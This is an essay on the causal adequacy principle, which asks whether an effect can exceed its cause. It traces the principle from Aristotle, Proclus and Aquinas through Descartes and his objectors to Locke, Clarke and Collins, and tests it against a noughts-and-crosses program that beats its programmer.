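# Can an effect exceed its cause? The causal adequacy principle and machines that outdo their designers

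## What the claim says, and what "exceed" can mean

The causal adequacy principle is the metaphysical claim that a cause must contain at least as much reality or perfection as its effect. Its best-known statement is in the third of René Descartes' *Meditations* (1641). Descartes thought it plain to anyone reasoning carefully that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing has at least as much reality as the thing itself. (An efficient cause is whatever brings something about, as a fire heats a pan.) He reasoned that an effect has to get its reality from somewhere and a cause cannot give what it does not have, so the more perfect never comes from the less perfect. Richard Lee, in *Descartes' Causal Principles* (2004), distinguishes this from a companion principle about ideas. Under that principle, whatever causes someone's idea of a stone must have at least as much reality as the idea represents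 the stone as having.

A related everyday belief is that a made thing cannot surpass its maker. Daniel Dennett, in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association for 2000–2001, describes it as the assumption that only a big, fancy, smart thing can create a lesser thing. For example, horseshoes do not make blacksmiths. Dennett rejects the assumption but thinks most people find it obvious. Applied to computers, it becomes the claim that no program can be more capable than the people who wrote it.

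Descartes's principle and the everyday claim are easy to confuse, but they differ in three ways. Descartes was talking about causes of every sort, fires as well as craftsmen, while the everyday claim is only about makers and the things they make. He compared an effect with everything that goes into producing it, while the everyday claim compares it with the maker alone. And he was concerned with "reality", which is not obviously the same as being good at anything. So a person could accept his principle in full and still expect a program to beat its programmer at chess, or reject it and still doubt, on other grounds, that programs will ever be capable of much.

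### Four ways to exceed a cause

"Exceed" has at least four meanings in these arguments, and people slide between them.

One sense of "exceed" concerns grade of being, or what kind of thing something is. Descartes ranked properties such as shape or motion lowest, things that exist in their own right (a stone, a person) higher, and God highest. Someone who takes up chess and becomes a master acquires a property but remains a person, so the scale has no bearing on who wins at chess. But in the same passage Descartes gave the example of heat, which only a cause at least as perfect as heat can produce in a cold body. He allowed that the cause might contain the feature either formally, by having it, or eminently, by having something higher. Heat, like skill at chess, is a particular feature rather than a grade of being, so this example may explain why a principle about being seems to apply to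 chess.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial intelligence, gives a clear modern example of the grade-of-being reading. Warning against idolatry, it cites the Book of Wisdom's claim that a man is better than the objects he worships because he has life and they never have. This ranking depends on being alive, so it would hold however well the object performed. The note also says that AI cannot possess many of the capabilities specific to human life, but that is a separate claim and needs its own support.

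"Exceed" can also mean that the effect contains more information than its cause. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results. The list contains a great deal that the person could not have written beforehand, so it exceeds its author in this sense, even though it is useless and is only ink on paper.

Skill is the most familiar of the four and the easiest to test, since a test needs only a task and a score. Pocket calculators have beaten their makers at arithmetic for decades, and Kevin Kelly's *The Paradox of Up-Creation* says we hardly notice. A daughter may play the violin better than either parent. Neither case is a problem for someone who takes the principle to be about grades of being, because the calculator is still a lifeless object and the daughter is a human being like her parents.

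The last meaning is originality, or whether the thing made comes up with something that others did not, in some form, put there. People can also have skill without originality, since a good forger may paint better than the artist he imitates and originate nothing. An article in the online magazine Mind Matters (2025) argues that machines can have the skill but not the originality. It says that AI can search a finite space of solutions by brute force, but that only humans do the creative work of narrowing that space in the first place. *AI can only find answers that exist to be found*, an online essay from 2026, makes nearly the same distinction. It argues that intelligence is a search process, and that a search returns only what its space already holds. It concludes that a machine will beat people badly at any task that really is a search over a defined space, but will have no advantage where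 nobody knows that the space exists. The essay recommends asking "surpass us at what" instead of whether AI will surpass us, which is good advice whether or not one accepts the rest.

Anyone offering a counterexample therefore has to say which version of the claim it is meant to refute. A chess program that easily beats its programmers counts heavily against the claim about skill. It counts little or not at all against the claim that a program is a lesser kind of thing than a person, and it leaves open whether the program ever had an idea of its own. Likewise, even a conclusive argument that machines lack life gives no reason to expect them to lose to their designers.

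### The designer and the total cause

Each of the four comparisons also needs a second term, the thing that the effect is said to exceed. The designer is only one part of what produces a working program. The total cause also includes the rules of the task, the machine and the billions of steps it carries out, the data, and any feedback the program gets when it tries something. Similarly, the coin-tosser's list exceeds what the tosser knew, but it does not obviously exceed the tosser together with the coin, the table and the air in the room.

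Defenders of the principle can count more than the engineers as the cause of an AI system. *Antiqua et nova* describes AI as the work of human minds, trained on material that humans generated, responsive to human input and sustained by human labour. If the comparison is with all of these human contributions, a program that beats the dozen people who built it does little to refute the principle.

One of Dennett's thought experiments helps to divide the credit between a designer and a machine. Dr. Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which sits up and writes a play, *Spamlet*. Dennett says we have to look inside the creature to decide who the author is. At one extreme, its memory holds the finished text, so Spakesheare is only a fancy device for storing and delivering a play that Frankenstein wrote. If Spakesheare runs the stored text through a spell-checker before typing it out,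 it makes a real but tiny contribution. At the other extreme, Frankenstein supplies only a stock of false memories (evenings at the theatre, unrequited loves, some shameful betrayals) and an obsessive wish to write a play. Spakesheare then tries out scraps and themes, throws most of them away, and judges what is left until there is a script. Frankenstein could still claim authorship if he had foreseen all of this in every detail, but such foresight would be miraculous. Without it, most of the work of finding this play among all the possible ones took place inside the creature, after Frankenstein had finished.

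Dennett asks, in effect, how much of the searching was finished before the machine was switched on. For this question, it does not matter whether the creature is made of silicon or flesh. The question has a definite answer in simple cases, and the simplest is a children's game.

### A program for noughts and crosses

The squares of a noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) board are numbered from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. A programmer knows only the rules of the game: players take turns, three in a row wins, and a full board with no row is a draw. The programmer knows no openings or traps and often loses.

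The program fits on a page and uses a general method called minimax, which Jesper Juul (2003), in *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, credits to the mathematician John von Neumann. A finished game is worth 1 if the program has won, 0 if it is a draw, and −1 if the program has lost. The program works backwards from these values. If it is the program's turn in an unfinished position $s$, the value of $s$ is that of the best position the program can move to, $V(s) = \max V(s')$, where $s'$ is any position one move away. If it is the opponent's turn, the value is that of the worst position for the program, $V(s) = \min V(s')$, because the method assumes the opponent will make the move that is worst for the program. On its turn, the program computes these values by following every possible game to its end, then picks a move with the highest value.

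There are 255,168 possible games. By Juul's count, the first player wins 131,184 of them, the second player wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. These totals are a poor guide to play. The first player wins just over half of the possible games, but the value of the empty board is 0 because every game ends in a draw when neither side makes a mistake.

The programmer now plays against the program, which opens in a corner, square 1. The programmer replies at the top edge, square 2. The program takes the centre, square 5, threatening to finish the diagonal at 9, and the programmer blocks there. The program then takes 7, which threatens to complete a row at 3 and another at 4, and the programmer can block only one. The programmer's first reply had already lost the game, though it looked harmless. Of the eight possible replies to a corner opening, only the centre avoids a loss against correct play.

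In HackerNoon's *I created an AI that beats me at tic tac toe*, a real programmer describes the same embarrassment with a program that simulates all the possible outcomes.

The programmer supplied the rules, the scoring, the method (borrowed from von Neumann), and the decision to write a program for this game. The computation supplied the value of each position, including the fact about the centre square, which was not written in the code and which the programmer did not know. In a sense that fact was in the rules all along, because it follows from them as a theorem follows from axioms. But people do not know everything that follows from what they know, and the programmer kept losing games despite knowing all the rules.

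The four readings give clearly different results here. The program exceeds its author in skill, since it never loses and the author does. The program is not alive, and the author's standing as a person is unchanged. On originality, a critic can object that the program did not invent the space it searched, but the author did not invent it either. On information, the page of code fixes every correct move, and whether a full list of those moves would contain more than the page does depends on how one measures information.

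A program can play tic-tac-toe without ever losing by looking up its moves in a table of just 22 entries, with no calculation (Chris Lomont, *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, 2024). The program's author still loses to it, despite having a brain that stores far more information.

Lomont's table is also relevant to the Dr. Frankenstein example. A program that looks up its moves in the table and a minimax program that searches for them are both unbeatable, but by Dennett's test they are quite different. The minimax program searches during the game, whereas the lookup program relies on a search completed before anyone switched it on, so the credit goes to whoever, or whatever, drew up the table. To tell where a machine's skill came from, one therefore has to look at how it was built, not just how good it is.

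The total cause, meaning the rules, the recipe and the running computer together, accounts for every move, so the skill did not come from nothing. A defender can say that the principle is therefore safe. A critic can reply that none of these ingredients could play noughts and crosses before the program ran, so nothing contained the skill if "contain" means actually having it. The word could instead mean only having what it takes to produce the skill, but then every cause contains its effect and the principle no longer rules anything out. Much of the argument from Descartes onwards is about whether "contain" has a useful meaning between these two.

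### How programs come to have skills nobody wrote in

Minimax is a form of *search*, which means generating many candidates (moves, programs, proofs) and testing them against some criterion. A program can search noughts and crosses completely, but Go has too many possible boards, around $2 \times 10^{170}$ according to *BetaZero*, a tutorial on teaching a machine noughts and crosses. For problems of that size, a program can search only a small part of the space, so it needs some way of telling which part is promising.

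*Selection* is the simplest way to improve without searching every possibility. One could start with a thousand noughts-and-crosses players that move by arbitrary rules, keep those that win most often, copy them with small random changes, and repeat, all without needing to know why the survivors win.

*Reinforcement learning* is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. A game-playing program, for example, might keep a running estimate of its chance of winning from each position and adjust these estimates after every game. The feedback is part of the total cause, because the programmer writes the rule for adjusting the estimates and the games determine their values.

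Those games need an opponent, and in *self-play* the opponent is another version of the same program. In a standard textbook exercise, a program learns noughts and crosses by playing against itself, with both sides learning. According to a worked solution titled *Introduction*, the program would in the long run learn the true value of every position, the same values that minimax computes directly, without a strong opponent to teach it.

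Go has far too many positions for a table with one number for each, so larger systems use a *neural network*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. The network doesn't need an entry for every position because it can respond sensibly to positions that never came up in training. The task in *BetaZero* is to train such a network to play unbeatable noughts and crosses purely by self-play, with no examples of good moves.

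A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually with further training on feedback. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of a model learning to predict what the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe would write next. The designer's share in a language model is especially hard to identify because the engineers choose the network and the training procedure, but most of what the model learns to imitate comes from people they have never met.

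## How the principle was argued for, from Aristotle to Descartes

The earliest argument comes from Aristotle (384–322 BC), who distinguished what a thing actually is from what it has the potential to become. An acorn is potentially an oak, and a child who has never touched a harp is potentially a harpist. In the ninth book of his *Metaphysics*, he argues that actuality comes before potentiality. He grants that potentiality comes first in the life of one individual, since every man was once only potentially a man. But something had to turn that potential man into an actual one, and Aristotle held that only a thing that already actually exists can do this. His examples are "man from man, musician by musician". He thought the series of actual things runs back to an eternal prime mover.

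People often explain this thesis with heat instead. A fire, which is actually hot, heats wood, which was only potentially hot. The example comes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who used it in the first of his five arguments for God's existence. Musicians are a harder case, because a pupil may come to play much better than the teacher, whereas a pan on a stove gets no hotter than the flame. Aristotle's wording allows this. He requires the producer to be the same in species as the product, meaning the same kind of thing, but he sets no limit on how good the product may be of its kind.

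Aristotle also discussed a puzzle about practice that some sophists had made into a paradox. People learn the harp by playing it, so the learner is already doing what he has not yet learned to do. Aristotle answered that whatever is coming to be has already partly come to be, so the learner must have some part of the skill from the start. This explains how practice can begin, but not where the rest of the skill comes from. It also allows a small actual skill to come before a large one.

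Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics* Aristotle applies the thesis to makers. A house comes from a builder who already has the form of the house in his mind, so in a sense the house comes from a house. This is an early version of the idea that a maker must already possess what he makes. The idea fits a builder working from a finished plan much better than one who works out the design as he builds.

### Proclus's proof

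Aristotle's thesis would allow a cause and its effect to be equals. Proclus, who taught philosophy at Athens in the fifth century AD, tried to prove that the cause is always superior. His *Elements of Theology* consists of 211 propositions with proofs, in the manner of Euclid's geometry. Torre de Babel's *Proclus* prints the seventh as an example of the method. In Thomas Johnson's translation, *Metaphysical Elements* (1909), it states that everything that produces something else is "better than the nature of that which is produced".

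The proof works by elimination. A producer must be equal to its product, worse than it, or better than it.

Suppose first that the product and its producer are equal. If the product can't produce anything itself, it lacks a power that its producer has, so the two are not equal. If it can, it may produce something equal to itself. But if this continued with each new product, everything would be equal and nothing would be better than anything else, which Proclus takes to be false. If it instead produces something unequal to itself, it does what its own producer did not do, since its producer made an equal. Equal powers have equal results, so again the two are not equal.

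Proclus next considers a producer that is worse than its product. A producer that gives a thing its being also gives it the powers that go with that being, so it can produce all the power that the product has. But then it could have given the same power to itself. It would have the ability, since it gave that power to its product, and it would have the will, because all things desire the good. It would therefore have improved itself before making anything better than itself, and so it would not be worse. The only remaining possibility is that the producer is better.

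The case of a producer worse than its product matters most here, because in that case the effect would exceed its cause. Proclus excludes it by assuming that whatever can give a power to something else can also give that power to itself. This assumption does not hold for ordinary makers. An engineer can build a crane that lifts ten tonnes but cannot make his own arms lift ten tonnes. A coach who is too old to sprint can train a champion. They work on steel, or on a young athlete, because these can be made to do what their own bodies cannot.

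Another assumption in the opening list of cases is that any two things can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. The crane is better than the engineer at lifting and worse at nearly everything else, and it is hard to say what would make it better or worse overall.

Proclus could have replied that his proposition covers only causes that give their effects being. In his system reality comes in levels, with the One, which is also the Good, at the top, followed by intellect, soul and bodies. Each level gives being to the next. An engineer who builds a crane only rearranges steel that already exists, so he is not a producer in this sense, and the crane is not a counterexample. But if the proposition is restricted in this way, it cannot be used to show that engineers must be better than their machines.

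Proclus used the proposition to argue that everything comes from one first cause. He argued, for example, that causes could not run in a circle, because each thing in the circle would then be both more and less powerful than itself. In a later proposition, he adds that whatever gives being to others must itself have, in a primary way, what it gives.

These ideas reached medieval Europe largely through the *Liber de Causis*, a book compiled in Arabic from the *Elements* that many readers attributed to Aristotle. Aquinas wrote a commentary on it and knew its real source. William of Moerbeke had finished translating the *Elements* into Latin in 1268.

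### Aquinas and the two ways of containing an effect

Aquinas gives his version of the principle in the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 4, article 2), where he argues that God has the perfections of all things, because any perfection in an effect must also be in the cause that produced it. A chapter of his shorter *Compendium*, which Patheos' *Today's Aquinas* quotes, likewise states that whatever moves a thing towards perfection "must first possess in itself the perfection it confers on others".

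Taken literally, this has the odd implication that if God made mud and frogs, God would have to be muddy and froglike. Aquinas avoids such results by distinguishing two sorts of cause. Some causes are of the same kind as their effects and have the same perfection in the same way, as when human beings have human children. Others differ in kind from their effects and have the perfection in a higher way. His example is the sun, which medieval natural philosophers believed helped to generate all sorts of things on earth, including some animals, although it resembled none of them. In the vocabulary Descartes later took over, a parent contains the child's humanity *formally* and the sun contains its varied effects *eminently*.

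Aquinas's rule is weaker than Proclus's because it allows a cause to be merely equal to its effect, as when a father is no better a human being than his son. The rule also covers an acorn growing into an oak. The oak exists in the acorn only potentially, which is an imperfect way of existing, and Aquinas did not think this alone could account for the oak. He held that an active cause was also needed, and that an effect exists beforehand in its active cause at least as perfectly as it does in itself.

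Formal containment is easy to check, since one can touch the fire and find out whether it is hot. In another part of the *Summa*, *The Procession Of Creatures From God*, Aquinas gives the example of iron set alight by fire, which has by participation what the fire has by its own nature. The example is convincing partly because anyone can feel the fire's heat before the fire touches the iron.

The rule may be untestable when it relies on eminent containment. If the only evidence that the sun contains frogs "in a higher way" is that the sun produces frogs, then no discovery about the sun could count against the rule. To avoid this, a defender needs a way to rank causes and effects that doesn't depend on knowing which produced which. Aquinas believed he had one in an order of beings that ran from lifeless matter through plants and animals to human beings, angels and God. The rule is informative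 to a reader who accepts that order. Thomists, the philosophers who follow Aquinas, still defend the rule. Pruss (2025) argues for it partly on the ground that understanding a cause brings understanding of its effect, and *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species* (2020) considers how it bears on the origin of species.

### Descartes's argument for God

Descartes rejected much of what Aquinas's followers taught about nature, but he kept this principle and used it for a new purpose. By the start of the Third Meditation he has set aside everything he can doubt, including the physical world. He is left with himself, a thinking thing, and the ideas in his mind. He wants to know whether any of those ideas could show that something else exists.

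In the *Meditations*, Descartes uses two measures of reality. A thing's *formal reality* is the reality it has by existing. An idea's *objective reality* is the amount of reality it represents its object as having. (This is confusing because "objective" now suggests something outside the mind.) All ideas have the same low formal reality, because each is only a state of someone's mind, but they differ greatly in objective reality, because some represent grander things than others.

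Both measures use Descartes's three grades of being: modes (properties or states, such as a thought), finite substances (such as a mind) and the one infinite substance, God. He set out this ranking among the axioms in his reply to the second set of objections, which Jonathan Bennett translates in *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (2006).

Suppose we number the three grades 1, 2 and 3, only to record their order. Let $F(x)$ be the formal reality of a thing $x$, and $O(i)$ the objective reality of an idea $i$. The argument then runs as follows.

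1. If $c$ is the efficient and total cause of $e$, then $F(c) \geq F(e)$. This is the causal adequacy principle itself, which Descartes calls manifest "by the natural light" of reason.
2. If $c$ is the original cause of what an idea $i$ represents, then $F(c) \geq O(i)$.
3. I have an idea of God, an infinite substance, so $O(i) = 3$.
4. I am a finite substance, so $F(\text{me}) = 2$.
5. Therefore I am not the original cause of what this idea represents. Something with a formal reality of 3 is, and so God exists.

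Descartes illustrates the first step with a stone as well as with heat. He says a stone cannot begin to exist unless it is produced by something that contains, formally or eminently, everything in the stone.

He then applies the principle to ideas, and the proof depends on this second step. The idea of God, considered as a state of mind, is only a mode and has a formal reality of 1, so under the first step any mind could produce it. Only the second step requires something greater. Descartes defends it by saying that if an idea contained something its cause did not, the idea would have got it from nothing. He allows that one idea may come from another, as one picture may copy another, but he says the series has to end in an original that really has whatever the ideas merely represent.

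In *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite*, Sinkler (1989) explains that critics usually consider the argument a failure because they doubt two of its premises, the one about the causes of ideas and the one that only God could be responsible for the idea of God. A common complaint is that we don't understand formal and objective reality well enough to know whether to agree. Mersenne, Gassendi and Hobbes raised objections while Descartes was alive to answer them.

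Descartes thought that some ideas could have lesser causes. He could have formed his ideas of other people, animals and angels by combining his ideas of himself, bodies and God. His ideas of bodies were harder to explain, because bodies have shape, position and motion, and he had so far found only thought in himself. He answered that shape, position and motion are only modes, whereas he is a substance, so it seemed that he could contain them eminently.

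This passage shows better than any definition how low the standard for eminent containment is. A mind with no shape of its own can contain every possible shape simply because substances outrank modes. Skill at chess is also a mode, so by the same standard a designer who plays badly would eminently contain a skill far greater than his own, and the principle would place no limit on the chess programs he might write. Descartes made the point about shapes tentatively and might have refused to extend it to skills, but he would have needed finer distinctions than his three grades to explain why.

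Descartes also considers how a finite mind might have acquired the idea of God without God's help. One possibility is that he has all God's perfections potentially, since his knowledge is growing and might grow for ever. He answers that the content of an idea needs an actual cause, and that merely potential being is, strictly speaking, nothing. This is a harsher version of Aristotle's doctrine, which held only that the potential depends on the actual. Another possibility is that several causes each supplied the idea of one perfection. Descartes replies that the unity of God's perfections is itself among the greatest of them, and that no collection of separate causes could have given him the idea of that unity. This reply depends on a special feature of God, so it gives no reason why many partial causes should not combine to make a stone or a machine.

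### The idea of an intricate machine

The first objections to the *Meditations* came from Caterus, a Dutch theologian. He argued that what an idea represents needs no cause, because being thought of is not a real feature of a thing. Descartes replied with the example of someone who has the idea of a highly intricate machine. He held that it is reasonable to ask where the idea's intricacy came from, and that citing the person's intellect does not answer the question, because the intellect produces all ideas, crude and intricate alike.

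Descartes allows three explanations of how someone could have the idea of a very intricate machine. The person may have seen a real machine of that design, may know a great deal about mechanics, or may have an intelligence so subtle that he could invent it without previous knowledge. In each case, all the intricacy that the idea represents must be in its cause, formally or eminently. Descartes adds that ignorance of mechanics could never explain why someone imagines a very intricate machine instead of a cruder one. He reasons in the same way that because the idea of God represents every perfection, its cause must have every perfection.

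Descartes used the example of the machine in both the synopsis of the *Meditations*, reproduced in the seminar readings *Life and Consciousness*, and *Principles of Philosophy* (part 1, section 17). In the synopsis, the idea of the machine is in the mind of a workman. The example is the closest he came to the modern claim that a machine cannot outdo its designer.

Descartes gives the example of a person who has the idea of an intricate machine. If the person saw a real machine, the cause of his idea contains the intricacy formally, since the machine actually had the wheels and levers. If he invented it, no wheels or levers existed, and the cause contained cleverness instead. So Descartes relies on the belief that it takes a clever person to think up a clever machine. That is usually true, but we learn it from experience of inventors, and it allows an inventor to arrive at an idea that nobody,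 himself included, had before.

More importantly, Descartes compares the inventor with the inventor's *idea*, whereas the modern claim compares the inventor with what the machine can do. The two comparisons agree only when the idea includes everything the machine will do. A clockmaker's idea of a clock comes close to including everything the clock will do. The noughts and crosses programmer had an idea that included much less. It was well within his powers, but it did not include the fact about the centre square. He therefore satisfies Descartes's rule about ideas and still loses to his program. Anyone who objects to that result would have to return to the general principle about causes, which concerns the total cause, including the computer and everything it works out.

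### Does "nothing comes from nothing" prove the principle?

All these writers thought the principle needed little or no defence. The usual examples show why, since in each one something passes from cause to effect. A fire heats iron, a rich man cannot give away more money than he has, and parents have children of their own kind. If every cause works by handing something over, it must have that thing first. Descartes describes causing as giving when he asks how a cause could *give* reality to its effect without possessing it.

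Descartes also tied the principle to an older and more widely accepted one, that nothing comes from nothing, but he was inconsistent about which supports the other. In the Third Meditation he uses the causal adequacy principle to infer that nothing comes from nothing. The inference is sound, because if a cause must contain what is in its effect, then nothing, which contains nothing, cannot be a cause. But it doesn't support the causal adequacy principle. In the second set of replies he says the two principles are just the same, and argues in the other direction that if the effect had something that was not in the cause, we would have to admit that nothing had produced it.

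But "from nothing" can mean two things. It can mean that a feature has no cause. Most people agree that this never happens, but it doesn't follow that the cause must contain the feature. Suppose that three straight sticks fall to the ground and happen to form a triangle. None of the sticks is triangular, and neither was the fall. Yet the sticks and the way they fell caused the triangle, so it didn't come from nothing in this sense. "From nothing" can also mean that nothing beforehand contained the feature. In this sense "nothing comes from nothing" does give Descartes what he wants, but only because it restates the causal adequacy principle, so anyone who doubts the principle will doubt it too.

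Descartes could answer that the sticks contained the triangle eminently. The worth of this answer depends on what "eminently" means. By his formal definition, an object contains something eminently when it lacks the thing but is great enough to fill its role. A bracketed gloss in John Veitch's translation of *Meditation III* describes the cause of a stone as having either the same properties as the stone or "others superior to them". In his glossary to *Selected Correspondence of René Descartes* (2013), Bennett says that Descartes's only explanation of having a feature eminently is having the power to cause it in other things, which makes the doctrine trivial. On that reading, the sticks, the sun and the bad chess player all satisfy the causal adequacy principle.

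Rubbing two cold sticks together warms them, even if the hands that rub them are cold too. Descartes could explain this because he thought heat was a motion of tiny particles. The moving hands supply motion, and the sticks receive it in another form. This is a good explanation because we can look for motion in the hands before we know what they will do to the sticks, so we could in principle find that the hands had too little. To apply the principle to ingenuity in the same way, Descartes would have needed a way to measure ingenuity separately in a designer and a machine, and a reason to think that the total never rises. He had neither. He had only three grades of reality, which put the inventor and the machine on the same level.

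## Objections from Mersenne to Mill, 1641 to 1874

Descartes sent the *Meditations* to other scholars before publishing it, and he printed their objections and his replies in the same volume. Several of the objections attacked the causal adequacy principle. The most memorable counterexample is in the second set, which was mostly the work of Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris.

### Flies from mud

Mersenne argued that sun, rain and earth produce flies, other animals and plants. None of these causes is alive, and he held that life is nobler than anything a merely physical thing has, so the effect has something its cause lacked. Few readers in 1641 would have found the biology odd. Aquinas had relied on the same belief about the sun.

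Descartes replied that animals have no reason, so they have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. He added that if animals do have some further perfection, it must have come from another source, so the sun, the rain and the earth are not their total cause.

The claim about animals follows from Descartes's view that an animal is a complicated machine. The critics in the sixth set of objections, in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), rejected it. They offered to bet him anything he liked that mechanics alone could not explain everything apes, dogs and elephants do. They warned that if it could, plenty of people would explain human beings the same way. Descartes replied that people resort to bets when they have run out of arguments. He allowed that animals have life and bodily sensation, and denied only that they think.

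This fits badly with his reply to Caterus about the idea of an intricate machine. On his own view, a fly is a machine far more intricate than any clock. If intricacy is a perfection, the fly has one that mud and sunshine lack, and Mersenne's objection stands. If it isn't, the idea of an intricate machine seems to need no special cause. Descartes had even suggested, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), that if God had made only a chaos and the laws of nature, all purely material things could in time have formed by themselves. In suggesting this, he came close to agreeing that simple causes can have intricate effects.

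His other answer, that the fly must have some further cause, can be used against any counterexample. If an effect turns out to be greater, by any measure, than all its known causes put together, the defender can say that it had another cause without saying what that cause was. Descartes openly accepted this, writing that it would be quite irrational to doubt the principle just because one could not find everything that went into a fly, since the natural light makes the principle obvious. But a principle that is compatible with every result can't be used to predict what will happen. If a program beats its author, the defender can correctly say that the author was not the total cause, but that gave nobody a reason to expect the program to lose.

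It is sometimes reasonable to save a principle by supposing an unseen cause. Around 1930, some radioactive decays seemed to lose energy, and the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an undetected particle was carrying it away. The particle was found in 1956. But physicists could calculate how much energy was missing, whereas Descartes had no such measure of perfection.

Descartes was right about the flies. In 1668 the Italian physician Francesco Redi put meat in jars, some open and some covered, and found maggots only in the meat that flies could reach, so the missing cause was another fly. But Redi learned this by experiment, and he could not have worked out which cause to look for by ranking flies above mud. The discovery also makes the example much less useful to either side, since a fly is no better than its parents, and the question returns only when someone asks where the first flies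 came from.

Another of Mersenne's objections, about the idea of God, has held up better. He argued that just as someone who knows one degree of heat can think of higher degrees without end, a finite mind could start from the small perfection it finds in itself and build up the idea of a perfect being. Descartes answered that this power of always going further must itself come from something more perfect than he was. He gave the example of counting, in which he could always conceive that there was a number larger than any he would ever think of.

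The rule "add one" is about as simple as a rule can be, yet repeating it leads to numbers that nobody has ever thought of. Descartes assumes that the power to apply the rule needs a source as great as everything the rule could reach, which is the causal adequacy principle again.

### The builder, the bricks and the scale

Pierre Gassendi, a priest who wanted to revive the ancient theory of atoms, thought that people had misapplied the old saying that an effect contains nothing that was not in its cause. He argued that this may be true of the material a thing is made from, but it is not true of whoever works on the material. A builder gives a house its reality, but he takes that reality from somewhere else and never had it in himself. Gassendi concluded that a maker contains what he makes only in the sense that he can shape it out of the available material.

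Descartes replied that this gets things backwards, because a heap of bricks does not contain the form of a house, so the form has to come from the builder. He had made a related point a few pages earlier, in reply to Gassendi's argument that we never really make up ideas such as that of a chimera (part lion, part goat), because we assemble them from ideas we got through the senses. By that argument, Descartes said, the sculptor Praxiteles never made a statue, because he did not get the marble from inside himself.

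Each of them is right about something. The bricks come from outside the builder, and the arrangement does not come from the bricks. But it doesn't follow that the builder already had the arrangement, unless he was working from a finished plan. A builder who props up a beam, dislikes it, and moves it until the room looks right ends up with an arrangement that neither he nor the timber contained when he started. Both men leave out this case, which matters most for a designer whose program goes on to try things on its own.

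Thomas Hobbes asked the more basic question of whether reality comes in degrees, so that one thing can be more of a *thing* than another. If it does, he wanted this explained as clearly as a proof requires. Descartes repeated his ranking, adding a level between modes and substances for incomplete substances (if there are any), and said that all this is completely self-evident.

Hobbes had asked what the ranking measured, and this doesn't answer his question. Perhaps the best guess is that it measures dependence. A dent cannot exist without a jug, but the jug can exist without the dent. On this reading the principle makes sense and is even plausible, since dents do not produce jugs. But a fly depends on other things at least as much as a stone does. So if the ranking measures dependence, Descartes can tell Mersenne that flies do not outrank mud, but only because the ranking leaves out what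 people care about in flies, or in machines.

### Locke on matter and thought

John Locke, in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), kept the causal adequacy principle, though he did not want to rest belief in God mainly on the idea of God, as Descartes had done. In the tenth chapter of Book IV, he argues from his own existence that something must have existed from eternity, because a real being cannot come from nothing. He also knows that he thinks, so either the eternal thing has always thought, or there was once no thought anywhere and it began later. Locke rules out the second option because he holds that unthinking matter could no more produce a thinking being than nothing could produce matter.

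Locke says that however finely matter is divided, its pieces still only "knock, impel, and resist one another", as large bodies do. His examples, in a passage quoted in UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, are globes, cubes and cones a tiny fraction of a gry across (a gry was his own unit, a hundredth of an inch). In the same section he says that whatever came first must have at least all the perfections that can ever exist afterwards, and that it cannot pass on a perfection it lacks. *Locke, God, and Materialism* traces several of these arguments to the idea that the less perfect cannot cause the more perfect, and finds the same idea in Ralph Cudworth, the Cambridge philosopher whose work Locke was using.

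Elsewhere in the *Essay*, though, Locke says that he sees no contradiction in God's giving some suitably arranged matter the power to think, and that for all we know we are such matter ourselves. The two claims are consistent because Locke objects only to thought arising from a cause that contains none. If God adds thought to matter, the total cause of the thinking thing includes a thinker, which it would not if matter were all there is.

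Locke's version of the principle is therefore unusually permissive about machines. It doesn't rule out people, who think, making something else that thinks, though Locke had only God in mind. It also doesn't rule out that thing thinking better than they do, because only the first cause of everything has to contain every later perfection, and an engineer isn't the first cause.

Locke argues that unthinking matter could not produce thought because he cannot conceive how knocking particles could ever amount to it. He had reason to distrust that kind of evidence, since he also could not conceive how bodies attract one another across empty space, and Newton persuaded him that they do. Locke concluded that God can give bodies powers beyond anything we could work out from our idea of body. A less devout reader could accept that bodies have such powers without attributing them to God. Bennett (2005)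 admires the chapter as deep and subtle but also calls it flawed.

### Clarke and Collins on wholes and parts

Two years after Locke's death, the question of what properties a collection of particles can have became a public dispute. The theologian Henry Dodwell had argued that the soul is naturally mortal. Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and friend of Newton's, attacked Dodwell's book. Anthony Collins, a freethinker who had been close to Locke in his last years, defended it, and he and Clarke answered each other in print from 1706 to 1708.

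Clarke used the causal adequacy principle in his Boyle Lectures of 1704, arguing much as Descartes had that a perfection missing from the cause would have come from nothing. He later applied the same reasoning to wholes and parts in arguing against Collins. A brain, like any piece of matter, consists of separable particles. If every particle were conscious, there would be many consciousnesses, but we find only one. If no particle were conscious, the consciousness of the whole would be something its parts lack, and it would have come from nothing.

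Collins answered that wholes often have powers that none of their parts has. No single particle of a rose can produce the smell of a rose. He later gave the example of an egg, whose matter has no sensation. After some weeks of warmth and rearrangement, that matter makes up a chick that has sensation, and Collins saw no reason to suppose that an immaterial soul had entered it during that time.

Clarke sorted the qualities of wholes into three groups. Qualities in the first, such as size and motion, are sums of the same quality in the parts. Those in the second, such as a rose's smell and colour, are effects in the mind of whoever smells or sees it, and are not in the rose itself. Those in the third, such as magnetism, are only names for effects that some other matter produces by its motion. He said consciousness belongs to none of these groups, because it really is in the thing that has it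 and isn't a sum of many smaller consciousnesses.

This reply is better than it may sound, and it answers most of Collins's examples. Collins never explained how an arrangement of matter could produce consciousness, but he did establish that a whole doesn't necessarily lack a property just because none of its parts has it. Clarke therefore needed another reason to treat consciousness as special, and his reason was mostly that consciousness seems so unlike everything else.

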